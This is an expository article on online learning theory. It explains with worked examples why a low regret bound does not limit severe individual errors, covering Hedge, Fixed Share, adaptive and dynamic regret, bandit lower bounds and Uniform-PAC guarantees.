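# Whether low cumulative regret limits severe individual errors in online learning

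## What a regret bound measures

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions, where a learner adjusts after each decision based on what it sees of the result. The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss over a run of decisions minus that of a reference strategy on the same run. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this quantity. Theorists consider an algorithm successful when its regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the average excess loss per decision tends to zero.

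A regret bound limits the total regret but doesn't determine how it is distributed across decisions. A total of a thousand units could come from a million decisions that were each very slightly worse than they could have been, or from a thousand that were as bad as possible. The same bound covers both cases, even though they would be very different records for a hospital.

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to the statistician Savage, who in 1951 compared the utility of an action with that of the best action in the same state. Milnor seems to have supplied the name. Savage disliked it, partly because "regret" suggests that the person eventually learns what the better choice would have brought. Often nobody learns this, and an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound without being able to compute its own regret.

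### The protocol and the feedback

The game lasts T rounds, a number called the horizon. In round t the learner picks an action Aₜ from K available ones, suffers a loss ℓₜ(Aₜ) between 0 and 1, and receives some feedback. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes the losses as a table with one row per action and one column per round, filled in before play starts but hidden from the learner. In the stochastic version every entry is an independent random draw, and each action a has a fixed mean loss μ(a). In the adversarial version the entries are arbitrary, so a theorem has to hold for every possible table. Seldin gives medical treatment as an example of the stochastic version, because outcomes are uncertain but patients do not play against the doctor, and spam filtering as an example of the adversarial version, because spammers try to defeat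 the filter.

Under full feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action after each round, as an investor learns the next day how every stock did, including the ones he did not buy. Under bandit feedback (the name comes from slot machines), the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, as a doctor sees how a patient responds to one drug but not how the same patient would have responded to another. This matters for severe errors because a learner with full feedback can find out that an action is terrible without taking it, while a bandit learner with no other source of information has to try it at least once.

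### Regret, gap and pseudo-regret

The reference strategy, or comparator, is usually the single action with the smallest total loss over the whole horizon, which only hindsight reveals. Against that comparator, with both sums running from t = 1 to T, regret is

R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(Aₜ) − minₐ Σ ℓₜ(a).

Regret is sublinear when R(T)/T tends to zero or below. Orabona and many others call such an algorithm "no-regret", a slightly unfortunate label because the total regret may still grow forever. Orabona's opening example is a guessing game. Each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the adversary reveals it. The learner's loss is the squared difference between the guess and the number. If the learner always guesses the average of the past numbers, its regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T whatever the adversary does. Over a million rounds, that bound is about 59, or 0.00006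 per round.

In the stochastic version there is a cleaner way to score a decision. The gap of an action is how much worse it is on average than the best one:

Δ(a) = μ(a) − μ*, where μ* is the smallest mean loss of any action.

The pseudo-regret of a run is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, Σ Δ(Aₜ). Grouping the rounds by action gives Σ Δ(a)·N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the learner took action a. (Seldin uses the name for the expected value of this sum, as do Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. Here the expected value is "expected pseudo-regret".)

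Expected regret can be large even when pseudo-regret is zero. Seldin gives an example with K actions whose losses are all fair coin flips. Every gap is zero, so any learner has zero pseudo-regret. Yet its expected regret is roughly √(½T ln K), because regret compares the learner with whichever action happened to have the lowest total loss, which can only be identified in hindsight. No learner can avoid this difference, which is why results for stochastic problems mostly concern pseudo-regret.

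The rest of the argument also depends on every term of pseudo-regret being nonnegative. Under adversarial losses, by contrast, the learner can beat the comparator in some rounds, and those gains offset errors in others.

### Which runs and which horizons a bound covers

Some bounds limit the expected value of regret and others limit regret on most runs. A strategy that Seldin analyses shows that expected regret can be low even when regret on a rare run is very high. There are two actions, and the learner knows the gap between them and the horizon, but not which action is better. It tries both equally often in an opening phase and then commits to whichever looked better. With a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, his formula gives an opening phase of about 3,700 rounds. Half of those go to the worse action, which adds about 184 to the regret. The chance of then committing to the wrong action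 is at most 1 in 5,000, which adds at most 20 to the expectation, so the expected pseudo-regret is at most about 204. But if the learner does commit to the wrong action, it takes that action for all the remaining 996,000 rounds, and the gap adds up to almost 100,000.

A high-probability bound instead guarantees that, for a chosen failure probability δ, regret exceeds some limit F(T, δ) with probability at most δ. Neither type of bound by itself implies a strong bound of the other type. If expected pseudo-regret is 204, Markov's inequality shows only that the total reaches 20,400 on at most 1% of runs. A high-probability bound, by itself, does not limit how large regret can be when the guarantee fails. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound while its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

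A high-probability guarantee sometimes requires a different algorithm. Exp3, a standard method for adversarial bandits, estimates each action's loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that action. When that probability is tiny, the estimate varies widely, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that this makes Exp3 unsuited to a high-probability guarantee. The variant Exp3.P adds a bias to the estimates and, over T rounds with K actions, keeps regret below 5.15·√(TK ln(K/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For two actions, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 16,800.

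Bounds also differ in whether the learner must know the horizon in advance. The strategy that explores and then commits needs T to set the length of its opening phase. Anytime algorithms such as UCB1 don't need T. UCB1 takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average result so far plus a margin that narrows as that action is tried more often. Seldin's bound for UCB1 holds at every T and gives about 829 in the example above. That is four times the earlier figure, but UCB1 needs to know neither the horizon nor the gap. The doubling trick is a general method for algorithms whose tuning depends on unknown quantities. It restarts and retunes the algorithm each time the budget doubles. *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (2012) reports that this makes its full-feedback bounds at most 8 times as large as they would be with the best tuning.

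A fixed-horizon bound on pseudo-regret also holds at every earlier round, since cumulative pseudo-regret never decreases, but it does not apply after round T. An anytime bound holds at every round, but if it grows without limit as T increases, it allows an unlimited number of errors over time.

### How many errors fit inside a bound

Suppose the pseudo-regret after T rounds is at most R, and let N(ε) be the number of rounds in which the gap was ε or more. Each of those rounds adds at least ε to the total, and no other round subtracts anything. So ε·N(ε) ≤ R, and therefore

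N(ε) ≤ R/ε.

Without further facts about the algorithm, a regret bound implies essentially nothing about individual decisions beyond a limit on their total error. Over a million rounds, a bound of 1,000 allows 1,000 errors of size 1, 10,000 errors of size 0.1, or an error of size 0.001 in every round. It also allows mixtures, such as 500 errors of size 1 and 5,000 of size 0.1. The average error is 0.001 per round in every case, and Dann and colleagues object to regret because it does not separate a few severe mistakes from many small ones. The bound also doesn't restrict timing, so the 1,000 errors of size 1 could all fall in the last 1,000 rounds, after 999,000 perfect ones.

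It is tempting to read "regret per round tends to zero" as "errors die out". The arithmetic for a bound of √T, a typical rate, goes the other way:

| Rounds T | Bound √T | Regret per round | Errors of size 1 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

From the first row to the last, the average falls by a factor of 100, while the permitted number of full-size errors rises by the same factor. With a slower-growing regret bound of ln T, the permitted number rises only from 9 to 18 over the same range, but it still has no upper limit as T grows.

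In the worst case, no algorithm can achieve a much smaller bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for every bandit learner, some stochastic problem forces an expected pseudo-regret of at least √(TK)/20. In the problem used for the proof, one action is better than the others by only about √(K/T), which is 0.0014 for two actions and a million rounds, and the learner cannot reliably identify it in the time available. The unavoidable regret here consists of errors too small to detect, whereas a gap of 1 between two actions would show up after a handful of trials. But a bound on the total does not distinguish errors by size, so it also allows severe errors that add up to the same amount. Whether these occur depends on the algorithm.

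If losses can reach M instead of 1, one can divide every loss by M, run the same algorithm and multiply the resulting bound by M. A bound of R becomes M·R, which still allows R errors of the maximum size, each now M times as large. With M = 1,000, the bound in the example becomes 1,000,000 and allows 1,000 errors of size 1,000. The bound is still sublinear, because M·√T/T tends to zero for any fixed M. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) conclude in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the goal of sublinear regret implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible.

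### When one hypothesis is perfect

The mistake-bound model that Littlestone introduced in 1988 is a favourable exception, because its limit on the number of errors does not depend on the number of rounds. The learner starts with N hypotheses, one of which is always right. In each round it predicts a yes-or-no label and then sees the right answer.

The halving algorithm starts with N hypotheses, one of which is perfect, and predicts by majority vote among those that have made no mistake so far. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits it to Barzdin and Littlestone. Each time the vote is wrong, the algorithm discards at least half of the remaining hypotheses. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ remain. The perfect hypothesis is always among them, so m cannot exceed log₂ N. With N = 1,024, the algorithm makes at most 10 mistakes, however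 many rounds it runs.

A better proof could not remove the logarithm from the bound. Suppose the unknown is a cut-off at one of n positions on a line. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, cite a result of Maass and Turán that the best possible mistake bound is then exactly log₂ n, rounded down. With 1,024 positions, an adversary can force 10 mistakes from any deterministic learner. For any set of hypotheses, the best achievable mistake bound is called the Littlestone dimension.

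The perfect hypothesis has no loss, so regret here equals the number of mistakes, and every learner with a mistake bound is a no-regret learner. The converse fails in general, but a partial converse holds if some hypothesis fits well enough. *Online learning of quantum processes* (2024) gives a version in which the learner updates only after a mistake larger than ε. Its regret then exceeds 2ε/3 per round over the rounds with updates, which a sublinear regret bound allows for only a limited number of rounds. If the bound over T such rounds is √T and ε = 0.1, T must be less than 225, so the learner makes fewer than 225 mistakes larger than 0.1, however long it runs.

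These bounds depend heavily on having a good hypothesis in the set. If no hypothesis is perfect, the optimal regret is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension and T is the number of rounds, according to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021). For d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 3,200, up to a constant factor, compared with 10 when one hypothesis is perfect. If the set is too rich, even a perfect hypothesis does not guarantee a finite mistake bound. Daga and Ramu note that cut-offs anywhere on the continuous line from 0 to 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no such bound exists for them.

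The halving bound also limits only the number of errors, so a wrong label on which a life depends counts as one mistake, like any other. The mistakes don't have to come early. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on the first million inputs, the learner discards none of them and can still make all 10 mistakes afterward.

### Three senses of "severe"

The counting argument defined a severe error as a decision with a large gap. The gap measures how much worse the chosen option is on average than the best one, regardless of the outcome in the individual case. Suppose one drug kills 1 patient in 100 and another kills 2. A doctor who gives the second drug makes an error of size 0.01, even though the patient survives in 98 cases out of 100. A doctor who gives the first drug makes no error in this sense, even if the patient dies.

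That death is severe in another sense, because it is a large realised loss. Pseudo-regret excludes such losses by design, and ordinary regret includes them only where the comparator avoided them. In Orabona's guessing game, suppose the adversary plays 0 for 999,999 rounds and then 1. The learner guesses 0 in the last round and incurs the maximum loss. The best fixed guess is almost exactly 0, so it incurs nearly the same loss in that round. If the learner's first guess was 0.5, its total regret is about 0.25, nearly all of it from round one.

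In the remaining sense, an error is severe because its effect is irreversible. Plaut and colleagues define catastrophe as irreparable harm of any kind, and their examples include serious medical errors and a crashed robotic vehicle. The standard protocol cannot represent such harm, because an action affects only the loss in its own round. One can let later losses depend on earlier actions, but then the comparator becomes hard to interpret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that regret compares the learner with a fixed action on the losses that the learner's own history produced, which may differ from those the fixed action would have met. Suppose the learner's first action breaks a machine, and every later action incurs a loss of 1. Over a million rounds, the learner loses up to 1,000,000. Every fixed action, scored on those same losses, loses at least 999,999, so the learner's regret is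 at most 1.

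## The Hedge algorithm when conditions change

The counting inequality N(ε) ≤ R/ε can fail for ordinary regret, so the Hedge algorithm can make hundreds of thousands of severe errors in a row despite its excellent regret bound. Freund and Schapire introduced Hedge in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997). It is a standard method for full feedback and is also used as a component of learners that can ask for help.

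### How Hedge works

Freund and Schapire's illustration is a gambler who stakes a fixed sum on every horse race and divides it among his friends, giving more to those who have been doing well. The literature calls the friends "experts". With N experts, Hedge works as follows:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1/N.
2. In each round, divide the stake among the experts in proportion to their weights.
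3. Observe every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Hedge's own loss is the average of these, weighted by the shares of the stake.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

A learner that can't divide its stake can follow one expert at random, using the shares as probabilities. Its expected loss is the same.

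After an expert has lost L in total, its weight is e^(−ηL)/N. The weight depends only on this total, so a loss in the first round lowers it as much as an equal loss in the latest round.

The regret bound comes from tracking the sum of all the weights, which starts at 1. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, use Hoeffding's inequality to show that Hedge's loss in a round is at most η/8 plus 1/η times the drop in the logarithm of that sum. Over T rounds, Hedge therefore loses at most ηT/8 plus 1/η times the total drop. The drop can't be very large, because the sum always includes the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL*)/N, where L* is that expert's total loss. This gives

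Hedge's loss ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Increasing η shrinks the middle term but enlarges the last. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), for which regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). Freund and Schapire's own bound is √(2T ln N) + ln N, about twice as large. For two experts and a million rounds, η is 0.00235 and the smaller bound is about 589.

### Two experts that swap halfway

Suppose there are two experts, Early and Late, and an expert's loss in each round is 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Early is always right in the first 500,000 rounds and always wrong in the last 500,000, and Late is the reverse.

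Hedge does very well in the first half, with a total loss of about 295. Late's share of the stake starts at one half and falls below 1% after about 1,950 rounds. By the halfway point, Late's weight is smaller than Early's by a factor of about 10⁵¹¹.

After the swap, each round multiplies Early's weight by e^(−η) and leaves Late's unchanged. Early's lead grew at the same rate for 500,000 rounds, so erasing it takes all 500,000 that remain. Early keeps more than half of the stake through the last round, and more than 99% until about the last 1,950 rounds. If the learner picks one expert at random each round according to the weights, the chance that it picks Late even once in the first 490,000 rounds after the swap is below one in ten million.

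| After round | Hedge's loss | Early's loss | Late's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 295 | 0 | 500,000 | 295 |
| 750,000 | 250,295 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 295 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

Regret never rises above about 295 and ends at 0.5, so someone who monitored it throughout the run would have seen no sign of trouble. Changing the learning rate would not help either. For any η, Hedge gives Early the larger weight whenever Early's total loss is smaller, which is the case until the end.

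Low regret is easy to achieve in this example because the comparator is so poor. Both experts lose 500,000, so a learner that tosses a coin in every round also has an expected regret of zero. A learner that switched to Late one round after the swap would have a regret of about −500,000. Hedge and both of these learners satisfy the regret bound.

This can happen with algorithms other than Hedge. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, give a similar example for squared losses, where the target is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. The learner guesses the average of the past targets, as in Orabona's guessing game, and its regret grows only like ln T. The best fixed guess is 0. During the second half, the learner's guess falls only from 1 to 0. With a million rounds in total, it loses about 1,000,000 in that half, while a guess of −1 would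 have lost nothing.

### Gains that pay for later errors

At the halfway point, Hedge has lost 499,705 less than Late. In the second half it loses 499,706 more, which almost exactly cancels that lead. Hedge loses at least 0.5 more than Late in 500,000 rounds, whereas applying the counting inequality to the bound of 589 would give at most 1,178 such rounds.

The inequality needs a correction for the rounds in which the learner beats the comparator. If the gains in those rounds add up to G, the corrected version is

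N(ε) ≤ (R + G)/ε.

With G = 499,705 and ε = 0.5, the limit is about a million severe errors, so it has no practical effect over a million rounds. A better early record makes G larger, so the same regret bound permits a larger number of severe errors later.

The original inequality holds if the comparator is the best choice in every round, because the learner can then never do better than the comparator. This suggests comparing the learner with something better than one fixed expert, as most fixes in the literature do.

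### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, let the comparator switch between experts a limited number of times. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, keeps one weight per expert as Hedge does. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, it adds one step to each round. After the usual update it takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally:

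new share = (1 − α)·(Hedge's share) + α/N.

No expert's share can now fall below α/N, however badly that expert has done.

With α at one in a million and η at 0.0114, the theorem bounds Fixed Share's regret at about 2,850 against a comparator that switches once in a million rounds. In the example, the comparator that follows Early and then Late loses nothing, so Fixed Share's total loss is at most about 2,850 instead of 500,000. Late's share is about 0.00004 at the swap and takes about 820 rounds to grow to one half, and the actual loss over the whole run is roughly 930.

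This is a large improvement, but Fixed Share still puts most of the weight on the wrong expert for about 820 consecutive rounds. If each of those rounds were a severe error, the better bound would help little.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knew the horizon and the number of switches in advance, since both are used to choose α and η. *Online Convex Optimisation* (2024) removes part of this requirement with an algorithm, RESET, whose regret matches the lower bound, up to a constant factor, for every way of dividing the run into segments. For losses with more curvature, the regret per switch can be logarithmic, and according to *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026), a variant called IRESET extends such guarantees to online convex optimisation.

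### Regret on every interval

Hazan and Seshadhri instead require low regret on every block of consecutive rounds, measured against the best fixed action for that block. They call the largest regret on any block the adaptive regret. In the example, Hedge's adaptive regret is at least 499,706, because Late is perfect throughout the second half.

Low regret on every interval implies low regret against a comparator that switches a few times, because the total regret is the sum of the regrets on the intervals between switches. Hazan and Seshadhri point out that the converse can fail because regret can be negative. A learner that does much better than the comparator on one interval can do much worse on another and still have low total regret.

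Their algorithm starts a new copy of a basic learner in every round, shifts weight toward the copies that do well, and discards most of the old ones to save time. For exp-concave losses, a curved type that includes the usual loss in portfolio selection, its adaptive regret is of order (log T)². In tests on random selections from 50 S&P 500 stocks over 1,000 trading days, the adaptive version improved annual yield by one to two percent over the standard one. That result concerns average returns, so it doesn't show whether the worst days improved.

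An interval bound carries no information about an interval that is no longer than the bound itself. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret over 50 rounds cannot exceed 50 whatever the learner does. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that Fixed Share, tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, has regret of at most √(½τ ln(eNτ)) on each of them. For two experts this gives:

| Tuned for intervals up to | Regret bound on each, and longest interval with no guarantee | Sum of the bounds over a million rounds |
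|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 66 | 65,600 |
| 10,000 rounds | 233 | 23,300 |
| 100,000 rounds | 813 | 8,130 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 2,785 | 2,785 |

Tuning Hedge for short intervals limits how long a run of errors can last, but it greatly weakens the guarantee on total regret. Someone who cares about severe errors might well accept that, although the tuning would rank lower in a comparison of total regret bounds.

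In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) sought one algorithm that would work for intervals of every length. They objected to plain adaptive regret because for many problems it can't be brought below order √T, so it guarantees nothing on intervals of that length or shorter. Their algorithm runs separate copies of a basic learner on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and picks which copy to follow at random, with probability proportional to its recent success. A copy that starts after the swap in the example is unaffected by the first half, so it quickly favors Late. Only about log₂ t copies are active in round t, which keeps the extra computation small.

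For two experts and a version of Hedge as the basic learner, their theorem limits regret on an interval of τ rounds ending at round s to about (16 + 40 log₂(s + 1))·√τ. Near the end of a million rounds this is 813·√τ, which is smaller than τ only when τ exceeds about 660,000. For the second half of the example, the limit is 575,000 over 500,000 rounds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee there. The constants probably reflect a loose proof more than the algorithm's behaviour.

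According to *Dual Adaptivity* (2025), later work has reduced the bound from order √τ·log T to order √(τ log T). If the hidden constant were 1, this would lower the threshold from about 190 rounds to 14 when T is a million. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) shows that such guarantees also imply bounds on discounted regret, which gives old losses less weight than recent ones. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) adds a penalty for changing one's action and recovers the best known interval bounds when the penalty is zero.

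None of these results can guarantee low regret on a single decision. If a fair coin flip determines which of two experts is wrong in a given round, any learner has an expected regret of one half on that round.

### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of actions u₁, …, u_T that may change in every round:

Σ ℓₜ(Aₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ).

If each uₜ is the best action in its round, no gain can offset an error and the counting inequality applies again. But this comparator is usually too strong. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that sublinear dynamic regret is impossible in the worst case. If the coin decides every round, any learner's expected loss over a million rounds is 500,000, while the best sequence of actions loses nothing.

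The bounds therefore depend on the path length P, the total distance the comparator moves. Online gradient descent takes a small step each round in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Zinkevich showed in 2003 that it has dynamic regret of order √T·(1 + P). The later algorithm Ader improves this to the optimal order, √(T(1 + P)), without requiring P in advance.

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives a version of the gradient descent bound with explicit constants, which allows a comparison with Hedge. Suppose the learner's action is the share of the stake on Late, between 0 and 1, and the comparator moves once, from 0 to 1. With the best step size for this case, 0.0032, the bound is about 3,160. Gradient descent moves the share by one step per round and stops at 0 or 1, so once the share reaches 0, further losses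 on Late have no effect. After the swap, it needs only 158 rounds to move half of the stake to Late.

Even with the step size that is best for a comparator that never moves, gradient descent backs the wrong expert for only 224 rounds, while Hedge does so for half a million. Gradient descent nevertheless has the weaker guarantee, since its bound on ordinary regret with that step size is about 2,240, nearly four times Hedge's 589. The regret bound doesn't cause Hedge's failure, but the failure can't be predicted from it.

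The general relationship between dynamic regret and interval regret is still unclear, according to *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026). Some researchers avoid the question by bounding dynamic regret on every interval. The best known bound for an interval of τ rounds ending at round s is of order √((1 + P)·τ·log s), with P measured inside the interval.

### What is impossible under bandit feedback

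All of these repairs rely on full feedback. After the swap, the feedback in every round shows that Late was right, and Hedge fails because it responds too slowly to this evidence. A bandit learner that has settled on one action gets no such evidence about the others.

Daniely and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can achieve a useful interval guarantee for all interval lengths. Suppose one arm always has a loss of 0.5 and the other always has a loss of 1, and the learner's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000. Each use of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so the learner uses it at most 2,000 times on average. If the run is divided into 4,000 blocks of 250 rounds, at least one block has an expected number of uses of at most one half, so with probability at least one half the learner never uses the worse arm there. Now suppose that this arm has a loss of 0 during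 that block instead. With probability at least one half, the learner still never uses it there, so it doesn't observe the change and loses 125 more than it needed to.

If the learner's regret is at most 100 instead, the same argument gives a block of 2,500 rounds and an avoidable loss of 1,250. A learner with lower regret checks the arm that looks bad less often, so it can miss a change for longer.

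Guarantees against a comparator with S switches are still possible. If the learner knows S, the algorithm EXP3.S achieves expected regret of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithmic factors. Whether one algorithm can do this for every S at once depends on whether the adversary can react to the learner. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) strengthens an earlier impossibility result by Marinov and Zimmert for adversaries that can react. Its adversary occasionally makes a bad arm good, then makes it bad again as soon as the learner tries it, so the learner incurs regret by checking and gains nothing from what it finds. If the learner's ordinary regret is of order √T, its dynamic regret must be at least of order S√T. With S = 100 and a million rounds, that is about 100,000 up to constants, whereas a learner concerned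 only with dynamic regret could achieve about 10,000.

An adversary that fixes all losses in advance cannot change them when the learner discovers the good arm. The learner can therefore keep using that arm, and its gains over the fixed comparator offset the losses from its checks. The same kind of offsetting conceals Hedge's errors, but Qian and Wei build their algorithm on it. Their algorithm achieves the optimal rate for both kinds of regret, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the losses contain no noise and the learner knows how often they change.

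*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) removes both conditions. Its algorithm starts with a low learning rate and tests whether some fixed arm would have done better on blocks of many lengths. It doubles the learning rate when the improvement is large enough. The expected regret is of order √((S + 1)KT)·(log T)⁴ for every S simultaneously, which settles an open problem from 2019.

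The logarithmic factor is large, though. For two arms, one switch and a hidden constant of 1, the bound at a million rounds is about 73 million, and it is informative only beyond roughly 1.5 trillion rounds. Without that factor, the bound at a million rounds would be about 2,000, which would still allow a block of 250 rounds in which the learner misses a change and loses 125.

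## A learner with optimal regret that never stops making maximal errors

A learner can have the best possible regret rate and still take the worst available action infinitely many times. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove this in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, first released as *UBEV*. The result concerns pseudo-regret, so unlike Hedge's failure, it doesn't depend on gains that offset errors.

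The paper gives the example of choosing drug treatments. A doctor would want to distinguish infrequent severe complications from frequent minor side effects, but regret measures only their sum.

A gap is an average over possible outcomes, so the example works only if the severe complications come from occasional bad choices. If instead a million patients all got a drug that kills 1 in 1,000, while the best drug kills none, about a thousand would die. Even a measure that separated large gaps from small ones would count these choices as a million small errors.

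### Forced errors at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16

Any learner whose pseudo-regret is at most c√T at every horizon T, for some constant c, can be modified so that in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on it takes one action fixed in advance and ignores the result. There are at most √T perfect squares up to T, and each of these rounds adds at most 1 to the regret, so the modified learner's regret is at most (c + 1)√T on every problem. This rate is still optimal, because no learner can improve on the order √T in the worst case.

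If the fixed action always has a loss of 1 and another action always has a loss of 0, the learner makes a maximal error in every forced round. It has made 1,000 of these errors by round 1,000,000, makes the next in round 1,002,001, and never stops making them. The errors become rarer, falling from about one in 2,000 rounds near round 1,000,000 to about one in 20,000 near round 100,000,000.

A learner can satisfy a slower-growing regret bound and still never stop making maximal errors. Dann and colleagues' proof covers every bound that tends to infinity, because an otherwise perfect learner can make one maximal error each time the bound passes a whole number. With a bound of ln ln T, those errors come in round 16, round 1,619 and around round 528 million.

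The theorem shows that a regret bound alone can't establish that severe errors will stop, because the changed learner satisfies the bound and keeps making them forever. Proving that an algorithm avoids such errors requires some other fact about it. The construction is artificial, since nobody would build a learner that takes a terrible action on a schedule, and the theorem doesn't show that any algorithm in use behaves this way. Some standard algorithms do keep retrying bad actions, though less often and in order to gain information.

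In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS (2017) published with the paper, one reviewer called the discussion of performance measures "a bit spurious" and recommended removing it. Another questioned the claim that algorithms with small regret may be arbitrarily bad infinitely often, because a single infinitely bad error would make the regret infinite. This objection is right if losses have no upper limit, but every reward in the paper lies between 0 and 1, so "arbitrarily bad" can only mean as bad as the problem allows.

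### When the errors can fall

A regret bound of 1,000 for a fixed horizon of a million rounds allows 1,000 maximal errors in the first 1,000 rounds or in the last 1,000. An anytime bound of √T rules out the early errors, since it allows only 100 maximal errors by round 10,000. But it still allows the late ones, because regret never exceeds √T while they occur.

That burst uses up everything the bound allows, but another long run of perfect rounds makes room for more:

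| Perfect rounds | Maximal errors that follow in a row | Rounds so far | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,999,000 | 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 11,998,000 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 4,000 |
| 47,996,000 | 4,000 | 64,000,000 | 8,000 |

Bursts can also arise without forcing. For example, they can come from the doubling trick, which *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) describes as a series of full restarts. For regret that grows like √T, *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) gives restart intervals of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which preserve the rate up to a constant factor.

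Suppose Hedge uses this method with two experts, one always right and the other always wrong, and follows one of them at random in each round. In round 524,287 it restarts for an interval of 524,288 rounds, discarding half a million rounds of evidence about which expert is right and giving each an equal chance again. With the usual learning rate for an interval of that length, it follows the wrong expert about 213 more times, nearly always within the next 1,400 rounds. The restart in round 1,048,575 leads to about 300 further errors.

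Algorithms with logarithmic regret can restart much less often. With the intervals in *Optimal Sequential Recommendations*, they restart in rounds 5, 21, 277 and 65,813, and then not for another 4 billion rounds.

### Learners that are slightly wrong forever

Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees limit the number of errors directly. For an error size ε and a failure probability δ, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it makes at most F errors larger than ε over an unlimited run, where F is a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ). The forced-error learner is not (ε, δ)-PAC for any ε below 1, because it makes infinitely many errors of size 1.

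A PAC guarantee says nothing about errors of size ε or less, however many there are. Many PAC algorithms stop updating once they have reached the chosen accuracy, so they can be wrong by ε/2 in every later round. Dann and colleagues' Theorem 2 sets out what does and doesn't follow from each kind of guarantee:

| Part | Guarantee | What it fails to imply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | PAC, with a limit of order 1/ε² | High-probability regret below order T^(2/3), even at the most favourable horizon, of order 1/ε³ |
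| (b) | PAC, with any limit | Sublinear regret at every horizon |
| (c) | High-probability regret at every horizon, with a bound that tends to infinity | Any finite limit on the number of errors |
| (d) | High-probability regret at every horizon | Sublinear expected regret |

Parts (a) and (b) follow from a calculation. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner can make at most 1/ε², or 10,000, errors larger than ε. In the worst case, over a million rounds, it makes 10,000 errors of size 1 and 990,000 of size 0.01. The total is 19,900, whereas a bound of √T would allow only 1,000. After 100 million rounds the total is about 1.01 million. Every further million rounds adds another 10,000, so regret grows in proportion to T even though the learner never makes another error larger than 0.01.

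Part (d) repeats the earlier point about runs on which a high-probability bound fails. If a learner takes an action with a gap of 1 in every round on 1% of runs, its expected regret is at least 0.01·T.

Parts (a) and (b) of the theorem mean only that a PAC guarantee is not enough to prove the regret bound. An algorithm can still have both kinds of guarantee, and the paper's own algorithm has a PAC guarantee and regret of order √T. A reviewer at NIPS initially misread the theorem as contradicting that algorithm.

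### A limit for every error size

Dann and colleagues define a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which covers all error sizes together. An algorithm satisfies it if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N(ε) ≤ F(1/ε, log(1/δ)) for every ε > 0,

where N(ε) is the number of errors larger than ε and F is again a polynomial. The algorithm doesn't take ε as an input, and a single run has to satisfy the limits for all values of ε. It therefore can't stop learning at some chosen accuracy.

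Their Theorem 3 covers limits of the form C₁/ε + C₂/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm with such a limit has the following properties:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, its gap converges to zero. For each ε there is a last error larger than ε.
- It is (ε, δ)-PAC for every ε, with the same limit.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret at every horizon T is at most of order √(C₂T) + C₁ + C₂, up to logarithmic factors.

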